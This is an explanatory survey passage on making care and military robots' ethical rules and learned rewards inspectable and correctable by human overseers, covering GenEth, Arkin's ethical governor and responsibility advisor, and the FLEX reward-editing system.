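Before building the later eldercare robot, Anderson and Anderson implemented a principle in a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer entered the time of each dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also entered the medicine's greatest benefit and how long it would take for that benefit to be lost. The robot used these figures to adjust its duty values as the hours passed. So it might accept a refusal at noon but notify staff at four,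 even though its principle had not changed.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe a version for both a simulated and a real robot. It can charge its battery, remind a patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been still for a long time, warn a patient that it will notify staff, notify them, or go back to looking for tasks. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how it chooses:

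1. It reduces its sensor readings and other inputs to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication".
2. A decision tree, learned from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, turns these perceptions into a value for each action on each of seven duties.
3. A sorting routine compares the actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses, and the robot does whichever action comes first.

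The table lists the robot's actions from best to worst for a case where the battery is full and the patient has refused a medicine after a reminder. It leaves out the two duties concerning interaction and immobility because every action scores 0 on them.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
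| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy and is otherwise the same. It ranks above seeking a task because of the seventh clause. That clause favours an action that is at least one grade better on minimising harm, provided it is at most one grade worse on honouring commitments, at most two grades worse on doing good, and no worse on preventing immobility.

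Warning's score for doing good is exactly two grades below that of seeking a task, so warning only just qualifies. If the decision tree had scored seeking a task at 2 instead of 1, the same principle would no longer support the warning, because no clause would favour either action over the other.

The values change with the situation. In one example from slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1. The robot then gives the reminder, even though charging would leave it more ready.

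The principle ranks all the actions, so the robot can use it to choose the best one as well as to rule out bad ones. Anderson and Anderson consider this important because right conduct includes helping people, not just avoiding harm. Their example is an imagined robot that interrupts its rounds to find a nurse for a resident in distress.

### Tracing a decision to its cases

An overseer who disagrees with a decision should, in principle, be able to find the clause that produced it and then the cases that produced the clause. GenEth's screen supports the second step. It shows each clause, translated into English, on its own tab, and a graph below the tabs links every case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. An overseer could then ask whether the robot's situation was like the case behind the clause, or whether the ethicists left something out.

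These links are easy to check because they consist of a few numbers. In case 1 of the 2014 paper's driving example, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, which satisfies the last clause. The paper says the case satisfies the clause about speeding, but it can't, because the two actions have the same value for speed. The paper seems to have swapped two entries.

Liao and colleagues admit that the existing version of the robot "cannot provide explanations", because it never recorded which clauses had decided a ranking. They propose a method that treats each action as acceptable unless another action defeats it under some clause. If an overseer asked why the robot didn't charge its battery, the answer would be that warning the patient defeats charging under the seventh clause. Warning does better at avoiding harm, and this outweighs both the patient's loss of autonomy and the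 benefit of a charged battery. The duty to do good plays no part because both actions violate it equally.

This is a good answer to a "why not" question, and an overseer can check it against the table of values. But the explanation goes no further than the clause, and Liao and colleagues leave the formal link between the principle and its training cases to future work. Their paper relies entirely on proofs and examples, so it offers no evidence on whether a nurse could use such an explanation to find a mistake.

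### The comparison with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. They compared the program's answers to 28 multiple-choice questions with those of five ethicists. The questions covered dilemmas in four areas: reminding patients about medicine, asking patients to reconsider a treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

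The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that nobody is likely to give such a sensitive decision to a machine.

The 88% agreement rate overstates the program's success for two reasons. About 60% of the questions were cases that the program had learned from, and its principles fit those cases by design. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Of the other four, the ethicist who agreed least often did so on 75% of the questions.

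The test shows that other ethicists mostly share the judgements that went into the program. It is weaker evidence that the principles work in new situations, and it provides little evidence about the robot, because the ethicists judged written dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson expect more agreement if the questions are reworded to bring out the ethical features. That is probably right, but a robot in a care home has to pick out those features itself.

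### Consensus, features and perception

The most common objection is that ethicists disagree. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, starts from the lack of agreement on a correct moral theory and draws its cases from several ethical frameworks.

Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth needs agreement about cases, not theories. They expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they add that hard questions get most of the attention, which makes ethics look more divided than it is. If ethicists can't agree about a whole area, the Andersons think it would be unwise to let such machines work in it at all. GenEth can also show whether people disagree about which features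 matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much each should count.

This is a reasonable answer to moral disagreement in general, but it doesn't settle who should be asked. The eldercare robot's duties and the examples behind its decision tree came from the project's own ethicist. Patients and nurses might score a warning about refused medicine quite differently. Surveys like those Malle and colleagues used to collect a community's norms would be one way to find out.

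A second objection is that people choose the features by hand, so the principle can't reflect anything they leave out. Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness. Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth starts with no features, and that a contradiction between two cases can lead the user to add one. This worked for the silent patient only because somebody thought of that case.

A published list of values could prompt users to think of other values. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) compiled one for robots in healthcare, education and private homes, had two focus groups of technology ethics experts validate it, and built it into a web tool.

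Somebody also has to list the robot's possible actions, which is manageable for a robot with six. But Berlinger and colleagues (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot for isolated older people, as one of a type that uses large language models to talk with users. Such a robot can say almost anything, so there is no short list of actions to score and sort.

The third objection is that the robot treats its ten perceptions as facts, so a good principle can still produce bad conduct if one of them is wrong. Anderson and Anderson argue that uncertainty should be handled in the parts of the system that supply the duty values, and that the principle should contain only what is ethically relevant. This keeps the principle readable, but an overseer has to inspect those other parts separately.

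Liao and colleagues begin to address the problem by considering a robot whose sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged. They add a perception for a faulty battery and rules about which readings can be true together, and the robot concludes that the battery is low. The method catches a conflict between perceptions only if somebody has written a rule for it, and a single wrong perception that conflicts with nothing would go undetected. If the robot misheard "in a minute" as a refusal, it would warn the patient, and every clause and case behind that decision would look correct.

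## Human sign-off on learned changes before a mission

The eldercare robot's principle could change only when an ethicist entered a new case. If a robot can revise its own rules after something goes wrong, a person needs to check the revision before the robot acts on it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed such a check for military robots, with funding from the US Army. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes this "responsibility advisor", a program that shows an operator the robot's rules before a mission and prompts the operator to accept responsibility for sending the robot out.

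The rules are explicit constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. A prohibition forbids the use of force in some situation, and an obligation requires it. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed use of force just before the robot acts. It blocks the action if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does, and it reports the constraint responsible. An obligation therefore also works as a permission, so removing one makes the robot more restrained.

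### Who answers for what

Arkin and colleagues want to be able to trace any wrongful act to particular people. The operator who authorises a mission accepts responsibility for using the robot on it, and anyone who overrides a constraint accepts responsibility for what follows. The person who wrote the rule and the person who translated it into logic are responsible for the constraint. The system also has to verify that the people in charge are military personnel, because only they have the legal authority to conduct such operations.

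Each constraint has an English description, which the operator reads, and a logical formula, which the robot applies, and translation between the two can change the constraint's meaning. In one example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art. The formula forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark, so it also protects people standing beside a church, whom the description doesn't mention. Neither version specifies a distance. An operator could therefore accept a description in good faith while the robot follows a different rule. The shopping robot avoided this problem because a fixed procedure generated the English from the formula, so the two always matched.

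Overrides deliberately make it easier to stop the robot than to lift a prohibition. One person can stop the robot without reading anything first, but lifting a prohibition takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator has to read an explanation of each constraint that the action would violate and tick it off, and the system then notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that lifts prohibitions, since the system could then err only by holding back. In a hospital, the same principle would let any nurse stop the robot but require two named people to let it pass closer to patients.

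A clear record of who signed off may not settle whom people blame. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the public. Respondents held soldiers most responsible for the lethal errors of robots under their direct control. When the robot was autonomous, they shifted some of the blame to the robot and its maker, and 40% held the robot itself responsible to a significant or very significant extent. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of public opinion as a whole. But it does suggest that people would still dispute the designer's share of the blame after an operator had signed off.

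### What the robot may change by itself

The ethical adaptor is the only part of the ethical software that learns. The course slides *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010) list two functions for it: restricting the robot during a mission and reflecting on its conduct afterwards.

During the mission, the adaptor keeps a running total that its designers call guilt. The total is only a number, and the designers don't claim that the robot feels anything. It goes up when people criticise the robot's conduct, or when an action does more harm than the robot had estimated beforehand. The amount added after an incident is:

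guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is a weighted sum of the harms plus an amount that depends on the operator's input, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions.

In a simulated example, *a* is 0.75, and both the threshold and the operator's input are left out. Two civilians die, adding 1 point each. Casualties are one grade higher than expected, adding 50 points, and damage to a building is also one grade higher than expected, adding 25. The total is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. As the total rises, the robot loses its abilities in stages, the most destructive first, and at 100 it loses all permission to use force.

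The total can't fall during a mission, so the robot can't regain a lost ability on its own. Only a review after the mission, or an operator who takes explicit responsibility for an override, can restore the ability.

Because the formula is explicit, readers can find things in it to object to, and an ethicist could dispute its weights in an afternoon. The two deaths account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the harm being greater than expected. The same deaths would have produced very few points if the robot had predicted them and the mission had allowed for them. The formula also allows more harm when a mission is more important. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism and don't recommend them for real use.

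After the mission, the adaptor can change the constraints themselves to make a repetition less likely. The advisor paper doesn't require these changes to add prohibitions or remove obligations, even though their purpose suggests they would. Operators therefore have no guarantee that a learned edit is cautious, unlike the adaptor's changes during a mission, which can only tighten restrictions.

A rule that can only tighten also depends on inaction being safe. Inaction is usually safe for a robot that would otherwise use force, but less so for a hospital robot. If a collision barred it from the narrow corridor until somebody reviewed the incident, patients at the far end might miss their medicine, so the restriction would need a fallback, such as calling a porter. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend this work to the care of children and older people, with further emotions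 such as compassion and remorse. A fallback would matter a good deal in those settings.

### Three rules for learned changes

Arkin and colleagues accept learning in the ethical software on three conditions:

1. Learned changes to the constraints take effect only between missions.
2. Before the next mission, the operator receives notice and an explanation of every change.
3. The operator accepts each obligation separately before authorising deployment.

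Freezing the constraints keeps the rules an operator read at the start in force until the end. It also keeps a bad rule in force until then, unless the adaptor happens to remove the relevant ability. A hospital robot works around the clock and has no missions, so the hospital would have to choose when its rules could change. If it updated them weekly, a robot making 50 deliveries a day could make up to 350 with a known fault. Forty such robots could make up to 14,000, enough for one or two contacts with patients at the earlier rate of one in 10,000. Updating at each shift change would shorten the exposure but require more sign-offs.

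The prototype handles notice and acceptance in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows the obligations one at a time in plain language. After each one, it shows related cases from the news with the laws that applied.
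4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed or been added since the operator's training, in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to accept final responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

Prohibitions get lighter treatment because operators learn the standing ones in training. This saves time, but the description of the fourth step covers changed or added prohibitions, not removed ones. A removed prohibition is probably the most dangerous change an operator could miss, and it doesn't appear in the current list. To show it, the software would have to compare the new rules with a saved copy of the old ones.

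That saved copy would also give the operator a better choice. In the five steps, the operator can only accept every learned change or call off the mission. They can't refuse one change and keep the rest, or go out under the previous rules. Suppose a ward manager on a night shift notices that the hospital robot has learned something odd. Breakfast still has to reach sixty patients, so if the only alternative is to switch the robot off, the manager will be tempted to sign. A button that restored yesterday's rules would make it much easier to refuse. Switching off a single rule would also be technically simple, because each constraint has a field that marks it as active or inactive.

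### Matthias's responsibility gap

The third condition only makes sense if it is fair to hold the operator responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it often isn't fair with learning machines. Traditionally, the manufacturer or the operator answers for what a machine does. But when a machine learns as it runs, they can't in principle predict its behaviour, so it would be unjust to blame them. Society then has to either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio (2021) still uses this argument as the starting point for an analysis of responsibility for AI.

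Arkin and colleagues accept that responsibility requires control. They rely on Matthias's own concession that when a machine stores its facts and rules as symbols, "we can always check the stored information" and correct it if necessary. So they exclude neural networks and other "subsymbolic" learning from the ethical components and allow only changes that a person can inspect. The operator can read the rules, which stay fixed during the mission, and can choose not to deploy the robot. On this view, an operator who deploys it has made an informed decision and can fairly be held responsible for it.

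Arkin has also defended explicit logic by arguing that its decisions can be explained. In an interview with Robohub, he contrasted it with deep learning, which may give good results but offers people no explanation of a decision afterward. Methods for looking inside neural networks have since reduced that difference, but they don't yet make a network as easy to check as a list of rules.

This is a good reply as far as the rules go, but the governor, like the eldercare robot's principle, depends on what the robot perceives. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately, and acknowledge that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Modern robots generally use neural networks for perception, and vision-language-action models also use them to choose movements. A governor could still vet those movements, but using neural networks for perception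 would bring back much of the unpredictability that worried Matthias.

Making responsibility clear doesn't necessarily make it fair. Arkin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that it would be unjust to hold a commanding officer responsible for the crimes of a fully autonomous robot. They reply that explicit acceptance at every step solves the problem. This establishes who agreed to what, but whether that person deserves the blame still depends on whether they understood the rules and had a real chance to refuse.

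### Whether the people who sign have understood

Arkin and colleagues ran one test of the advisor, in which an experimenter played a naive user who logged on and tried to start two missions. In one, based on a 2006 press report, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly showed that the operator's orders required action against such groups but that the laws of war prohibited it near cultural property. The other mission re-enacted an incident that had probably involved violations, and the advisor showed the operator's duties towards prisoners.

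The test showed that the right text appeared on the screen. Because the experimenter already knew what the text should contain, the test couldn't show whether an ordinary operator would read it, understand it or refuse a bad mission because of it. Arkin and colleagues mention further experiments, then under way, to test whether people who used the advisor followed the laws of war more closely than people who didn't. The project's final report, from September 2009, describes the advisor only as "prototyped and demonstrated" and gives no results from users.

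In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin reviews research on ethical software for robots but mentions no trial of the advisor. He reports that colleagues had adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when the relationship between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver deteriorates. He describes the whole field as in "very early stages of basic research". When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department intended to use the architecture, Arkin didn't know, and said that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

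The premise that a signature shows understanding is untested in this design, and there are reasons to doubt it. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The operator chooses from missions a commander has already approved and reads rules specialists have written, both of which suggest fairly strongly that everything is in order. Accepting a rule takes the same click whether or not the operator has studied it. The design also supplies expert opinions with past missions, which may help operators think but could equally replace their own thinking.

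Repetition probably makes this worse. Suppose the hospital robot has twenty obligations and a manager accepts them at the start of each of three daily shifts. That is 420 acceptances a week, which take three and a half hours at thirty seconds each. If the robot learns one new rule that week, only one of the 420 concerns anything the staff haven't accepted before. A manager who clicks through the list will be right almost every time, and so will get little practice at examining a rule that needs attention. It would be better to show only the new rule, next to the old version, and leave the unchanged ones for a periodic review.

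Even a careful reader can miss what a rule will do, as with the rule that left a hospital bed blocked. The prototype lets operators rehearse a mission in simulation, but it offers this on the screen where they choose the mission, before they have seen the rules. The rehearsal would be more useful after a learned change. The manager could predict what the robot will do when it meets a bed in the narrow corridor, then run the simulation to check whether they had understood the rule. The new rules would still need a cautious release to a few robots first.

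A hospital could also measure how well its sign-off works by occasionally adding a deliberately bad rule to the list, blocked from ever reaching the robot, and counting how often managers refuse it. Managers who miss one planted error in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so the hospital would need roughly 29 catches without a miss to be fairly confident that its managers miss fewer than one in ten. With one planted error a week, that would take more than six months.

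## Correcting a learned reward in plain language

Most of the robots described so far keep their rules as sentences or short formulas that a person can read and dispute. Many learning robots have a reward function instead. When the hospital robot passes too close to a patient, any nurse could say "keep away from people with walking frames," but few would know which numbers in the reward function to change. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University built FLEX, a system that turns such sentences into edits to a reward. They describe it in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) and test it mainly on a robot arm that carries things across a table.

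### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

FLEX uses a linear reward, which adds up weighted features along the robot's path τ:

R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ)

Each Φ is a feature, such as the length of the path, and each θ is its weight. If the robot behaves badly, the fault may lie in the list of features or in the weights.

FLEX uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from demonstrations. It assumes that people make mistakes but choose better paths more often, so the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θᵀΦ(τ)).

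Many rewards explain the same recordings. Someone who carries coffee around the left side of a laptop may be protecting the laptop or avoiding the right-hand edge of the table.

People also can't attend to everything at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu describe a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright while moving it past a laptop at varying distances. They give each feature an attention level β as well as a weight θ, and only the product βθ affects the demonstrations. If that product is near zero for the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

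The robot therefore looks for relevant features that vary widely between demonstrations. It says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks the person to demonstrate again with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after watching the robot.

This would probably not have helped at the hospital, because the method treats low variation as a sign that people care about something. If the hurried porters passed every patient at about thirty centimetres, the robot would infer that they firmly preferred that distance and would have no reason to ask.

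### Learning from a push

A person can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) traces this approach to Bajcsy and colleagues, who in 2017 treated a push as evidence about the person's reward function and had the robot update its weights while it was still moving. In user studies reported in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), people spent less time and effort with an arm that learned from pushes than with one that had a conventional controller.

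A single push changes several features. Pushing the hospital robot away from a patient also lengthens its route and brings it nearer the wall. If the robot treats all of these changes as intended, it may learn to stay close to walls, and the person has to push it again to correct this. In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues reduced the problem by updating only the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues found in simulations that, when the user's pushes were imprecise, this worked better than updating every feature.

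Neither version helps if the robot has no feature for what the person means. Bobu and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a robot that estimates how well its known features explain a correction. In 2021 they let people teach a missing feature by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to the far side of the table. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each of these movements.

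Traces can be ambiguous too, since moving away from a laptop may also mean moving away from the cup beside it. Ngui and colleagues let the person move the laptop while the robot's path stays the same, so that only the laptop can explain the change. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of their models could identify the laptop as the relevant object from the arm's movements, but one could when the laptop moved instead. The researchers generated these traces themselves and have not yet studied how users would choose between moving the robot and moving the object.

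A sentence can name the laptop, but speech can also be ambiguous, as Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) show in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*. If a teacher says "no, do it quickly" after a robot has handled a red square, the rule may concern red things, squares, or only red squares. Their system keeps all three possibilities and counts later evidence for and against each.

### Add, generalise, mask

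With FLEX, a person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model receives the correction along with a description of the scene, the earlier corrections and the current features. It then edits the list of features in three steps:

1. **ADD:** The model judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
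2. **GENERALIZE:** The model states the intent behind the correction, such as protecting devices from spills. It checks every feature against this intent and may widen "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronics".
3. **MASK:** The model considers each feature separately and removes any that the task doesn't need, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

ADD comes first so that a new feature also goes through the other two steps. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, the model could not widen the laptop feature. MASK comes last so that the model judges features in their final form.

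The person's words only determine which features are on the list, and the robot still learns the weights from demonstrations. A nurse could add "distance to walking frames" to the hospital robot's list, but the porters' old recordings would probably give the new feature little weight, so somebody would also have to record deliveries that keep a proper distance.

### Two paths past a laptop

Suppose a robot can carry coffee along either of two paths. Path A has a length of 1.0 and a closeness to a laptop of 0.9. Path B has a length of 1.4 and a closeness of 0.1. Every feature in the reward has a weight of −1. The table shows what happens as a person edits the features and then replaces the laptop with a phone in the same place.

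| Features in the reward | Object on the table | Path A | Path B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Laptop | −1.0 | −1.4 | A |
| Length, closeness to laptop | Laptop | −1.9 | −1.5 | B |
| Length, closeness to laptop | Phone | −1.0 | −1.4 | A |
| Length, closeness to electronics | Phone | −1.9 | −1.5 | B |

Adding the laptop feature corrects the behaviour, but the fault returns when a phone is on the table instead. Generalising the feature to electronics fixes both cases. This works only if the scene description labels the phone as electronic, because FLEX generalises using properties already listed for each object.

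As with the hospital robot's reward, the result depends on the weights. The robot takes path B only if the weight on closeness is below −0.5.

The code behind a feature can also cause errors. FLEX's example code for the language model averages a distance feature over all matching objects. Suppose the laptop is back on the table and there are two phones in the room, both far from either path. The phones lower the average closeness to electronics to 0.3 on path A and about 0.03 on path B. The scores become −1.30 and −1.43, so the robot passes close to the laptop again.

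On a ward, the same averaging would make the robot less careful around a patient with a walking frame whenever other patients with frames were further away. An overseer who saw only the name "distance to electronics" or "distance to walking frames" would have no reason to suspect this. A test with several objects would reveal the problem, and one way to fix it would be to measure the distance to the nearest object.

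### How well the edits worked

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, a robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, while a fridge was irrelevant. Each of seven scenarios began with a faulty list of features that needed a particular combination of edits. After a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", the robot learned its weights from simulated expert demonstrations. The researchers scored its behaviour from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible.

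The study compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE, an earlier system, only adds features. The second method starts from a long list of features and only removes them, and the third asks the language model for a complete new list in one request. All four used GPT-4o as the language model.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds | Only removes | One request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
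| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, which gave it an advantage. The comparison with the single request is the most informative, because that method could make any edit. It did nearly as well as FLEX when it had to add one feature and remove another, but scored only 0.64 when it just had to add a feature. Breaking the job into steps made the results more predictable.

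The separate steps still made mistakes. Over 105 trials each, ADD was wrong nine times, GENERALIZE six times and MASK four times. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one. Newer language models would probably make fewer, but a person should still see the proposed edit before the robot adopts it, as the shopping robot's "suppose" command allowed.

Mistaken removals are the most worrying, because the language model reviews the whole list after every correction. If nobody is in the room, a remark about coffee could lead it to drop a feature that protects people. A hospital could prevent this by locking certain features so that only a named overseer can remove them.

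### When good behaviour hides a wrong feature

Longer tests used a simulated robot arm and sequences of five corrections, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. In the example with the coffee cup, the user wants to protect all electronics:

1. There is only a bowl on the table. The user wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so the robot adds a feature for it.
2. A laptop appears. The user says "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds a feature for the laptop.
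3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, so the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The user tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and it removes that feature.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot keeps away from both, and the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone. The robot now ignores the phone, and the user has to correct it again before it generalises to electronics.

In the fourth situation, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The researchers conclude that "behavioral alignment can mask representational misalignment". A person watching the arm would see nothing wrong, but could find the problem by reading the list of features, which doesn't include phones.

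The other sequences involved carrying a lit candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones. In all three sequences, FLEX learned the correct reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed five corrections each for FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE on task performance (p = .035), understanding what they wanted (p = .006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = .047). They also rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only removes features on understanding what they wanted (p = .031), but the difference in avoiding unintended changes was not significant (p = .074). FLEX had no significant advantage in ease of use.

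This study made the overseer's job easier than it would be in practice. Participants were each given a preference and shown the ideal movement next to the robot's current one, so they didn't have to notice by themselves that something was wrong. The screen offered replays, camera angles and a text box, but no list of features, so a participant who reached the overlapping phone and laptop had no way to find the hidden fault.

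Participants also watched a simulation, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. Nobody has yet tested FLEX with a person correcting a physical robot as it works.

### Corrections about how much something matters

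FLEX can't act on the strength of a preference. If the robot already has a laptop feature and a user says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the sentence doesn't change the feature's weight. This is a serious gap for the hospital, where a nurse might well complain that the robot keeps away from patients but not far enough.

FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For instance, a patient with poor eyesight might want the robot to come unusually close so she can find her tray. The model might treat that request as a mistake, or apply it to patients who would hate it.

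Simple choices between paths could supply the missing weights. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show a person two paths and ask which is better. The robot starts out confident about the weights it learned well from earlier demonstrations and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It makes no assumption about features neglected in the demonstrations, so the most informative questions are about those. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

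In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the better starting assumptions and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward, and they helped more together.

Telling people which features to look at carries a risk, because after giving such an explanation the robot assumes that their answer depends only on those features. If it asks about distance to the laptop and the person rejects a path because it nearly hits somebody's elbow, the robot will draw a false conclusion about how close it should get to the laptop. A button for "neither, for another reason" would be a simple safeguard.

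### Whether people understand a reward they can read

An overseer can read a reward's weights and still not know what the robot will do. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) suggest replacing the full list of features and weights with fewer features, broader concepts that each combine several features, or examples of behaviour, such as the robot's best and worst paths.

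Another option is to split each action's score into bars, one for each feature. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested such bars in an experiment with 124 people. In the laptop example, the bars would show that path A loses 1.0 for length and 0.9 for closeness, while path B loses 1.4 for length and 0.1 for closeness. A person could quickly see why the robot takes the longer path and how small a change would make it choose the other.

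Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to test whether a person has understood a reward:

- The person describes in their own words how the robot decides.
- The person picks the relevant features from a list and gives them weights.
- The person looks at several paths and picks the one that the reward favours.
- The person demonstrates the best path, and the score depends on how much reward it earns.

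The proposed formula for the last test is 1 − (R* − R_H)/R*, where R* is the reward of the best path and R_H is the reward of the person's path. It works only when rewards are positive. In the laptop example, someone who wrongly demonstrated path A would score 1.27, higher than the 1 given for the right answer. FLEX avoids this problem by scoring every path against both the worst path and the best.

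*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) tested such explanations on people. When the reward had more features, people worked harder and understood it less. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, although full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Using broader concepts was the next best way to support understanding, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

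These results favour the short lists that MASK and GENERALIZE produce. They also suggest that an overseer should be able to expand a broad feature such as "electronics" to see what it covers, since the name alone does not show the averaging.

In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found that her measures of agreement between a person and a robot fell into two groups, one concerning features and weights and the other concerning behaviour. A ward manager could therefore correctly say that the robot gives weight to walking frames and still be wrong about which way it will go around one, which is a reason to test people in more than one way.

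### A driver's test for rewards

An overseer who understands a reward perfectly still has to decide whether it is the right one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a "driver's test", a short set of questions that a robot passes only if its values match a person's. They define a robot as exactly aligned in an environment if, starting from any situation, its behaviour earns the most reward possible under the person's reward function. Approximate alignment allows a shortfall of up to ε.

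One form of the test asks the robot which of two paths it prefers. If it prefers B to A, its weights θ′ must satisfy θ′ᵀ(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0. For the two paths past the laptop, this becomes:

0.4θ′(length) − 0.8θ′(closeness) > 0

With a weight of −1 on length, the robot gives the right answer only if its weight on closeness is below −0.5, the same threshold as before.

Another question can check whether the robot is too cautious. Suppose path C avoids the laptop but has length 3.0, and the person thinks the long detour is silly. A robot that prefers B to C must have a weight on closeness above −16. The two answers together place the weight between −16 and −0.5. Any robot in that range will choose path B from the three, so the overseer doesn't need to know the exact weight.

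A complete test compares the best actions with the worse ones in every situation. Many of these comparisons are redundant, and removing them can leave a very short test. Brown and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal, ordinary squares and water, where two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

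Passing the test guarantees exact alignment only under these assumptions:

- The robot is rational, which means that it always acts to maximise its own reward.
- The person's reward and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same features.
- The tester knows the person's reward exactly.
- The tester can read the robot's weights, query its rewards or its estimates of future reward, or ask it to compare paths, and the answers are accurate.
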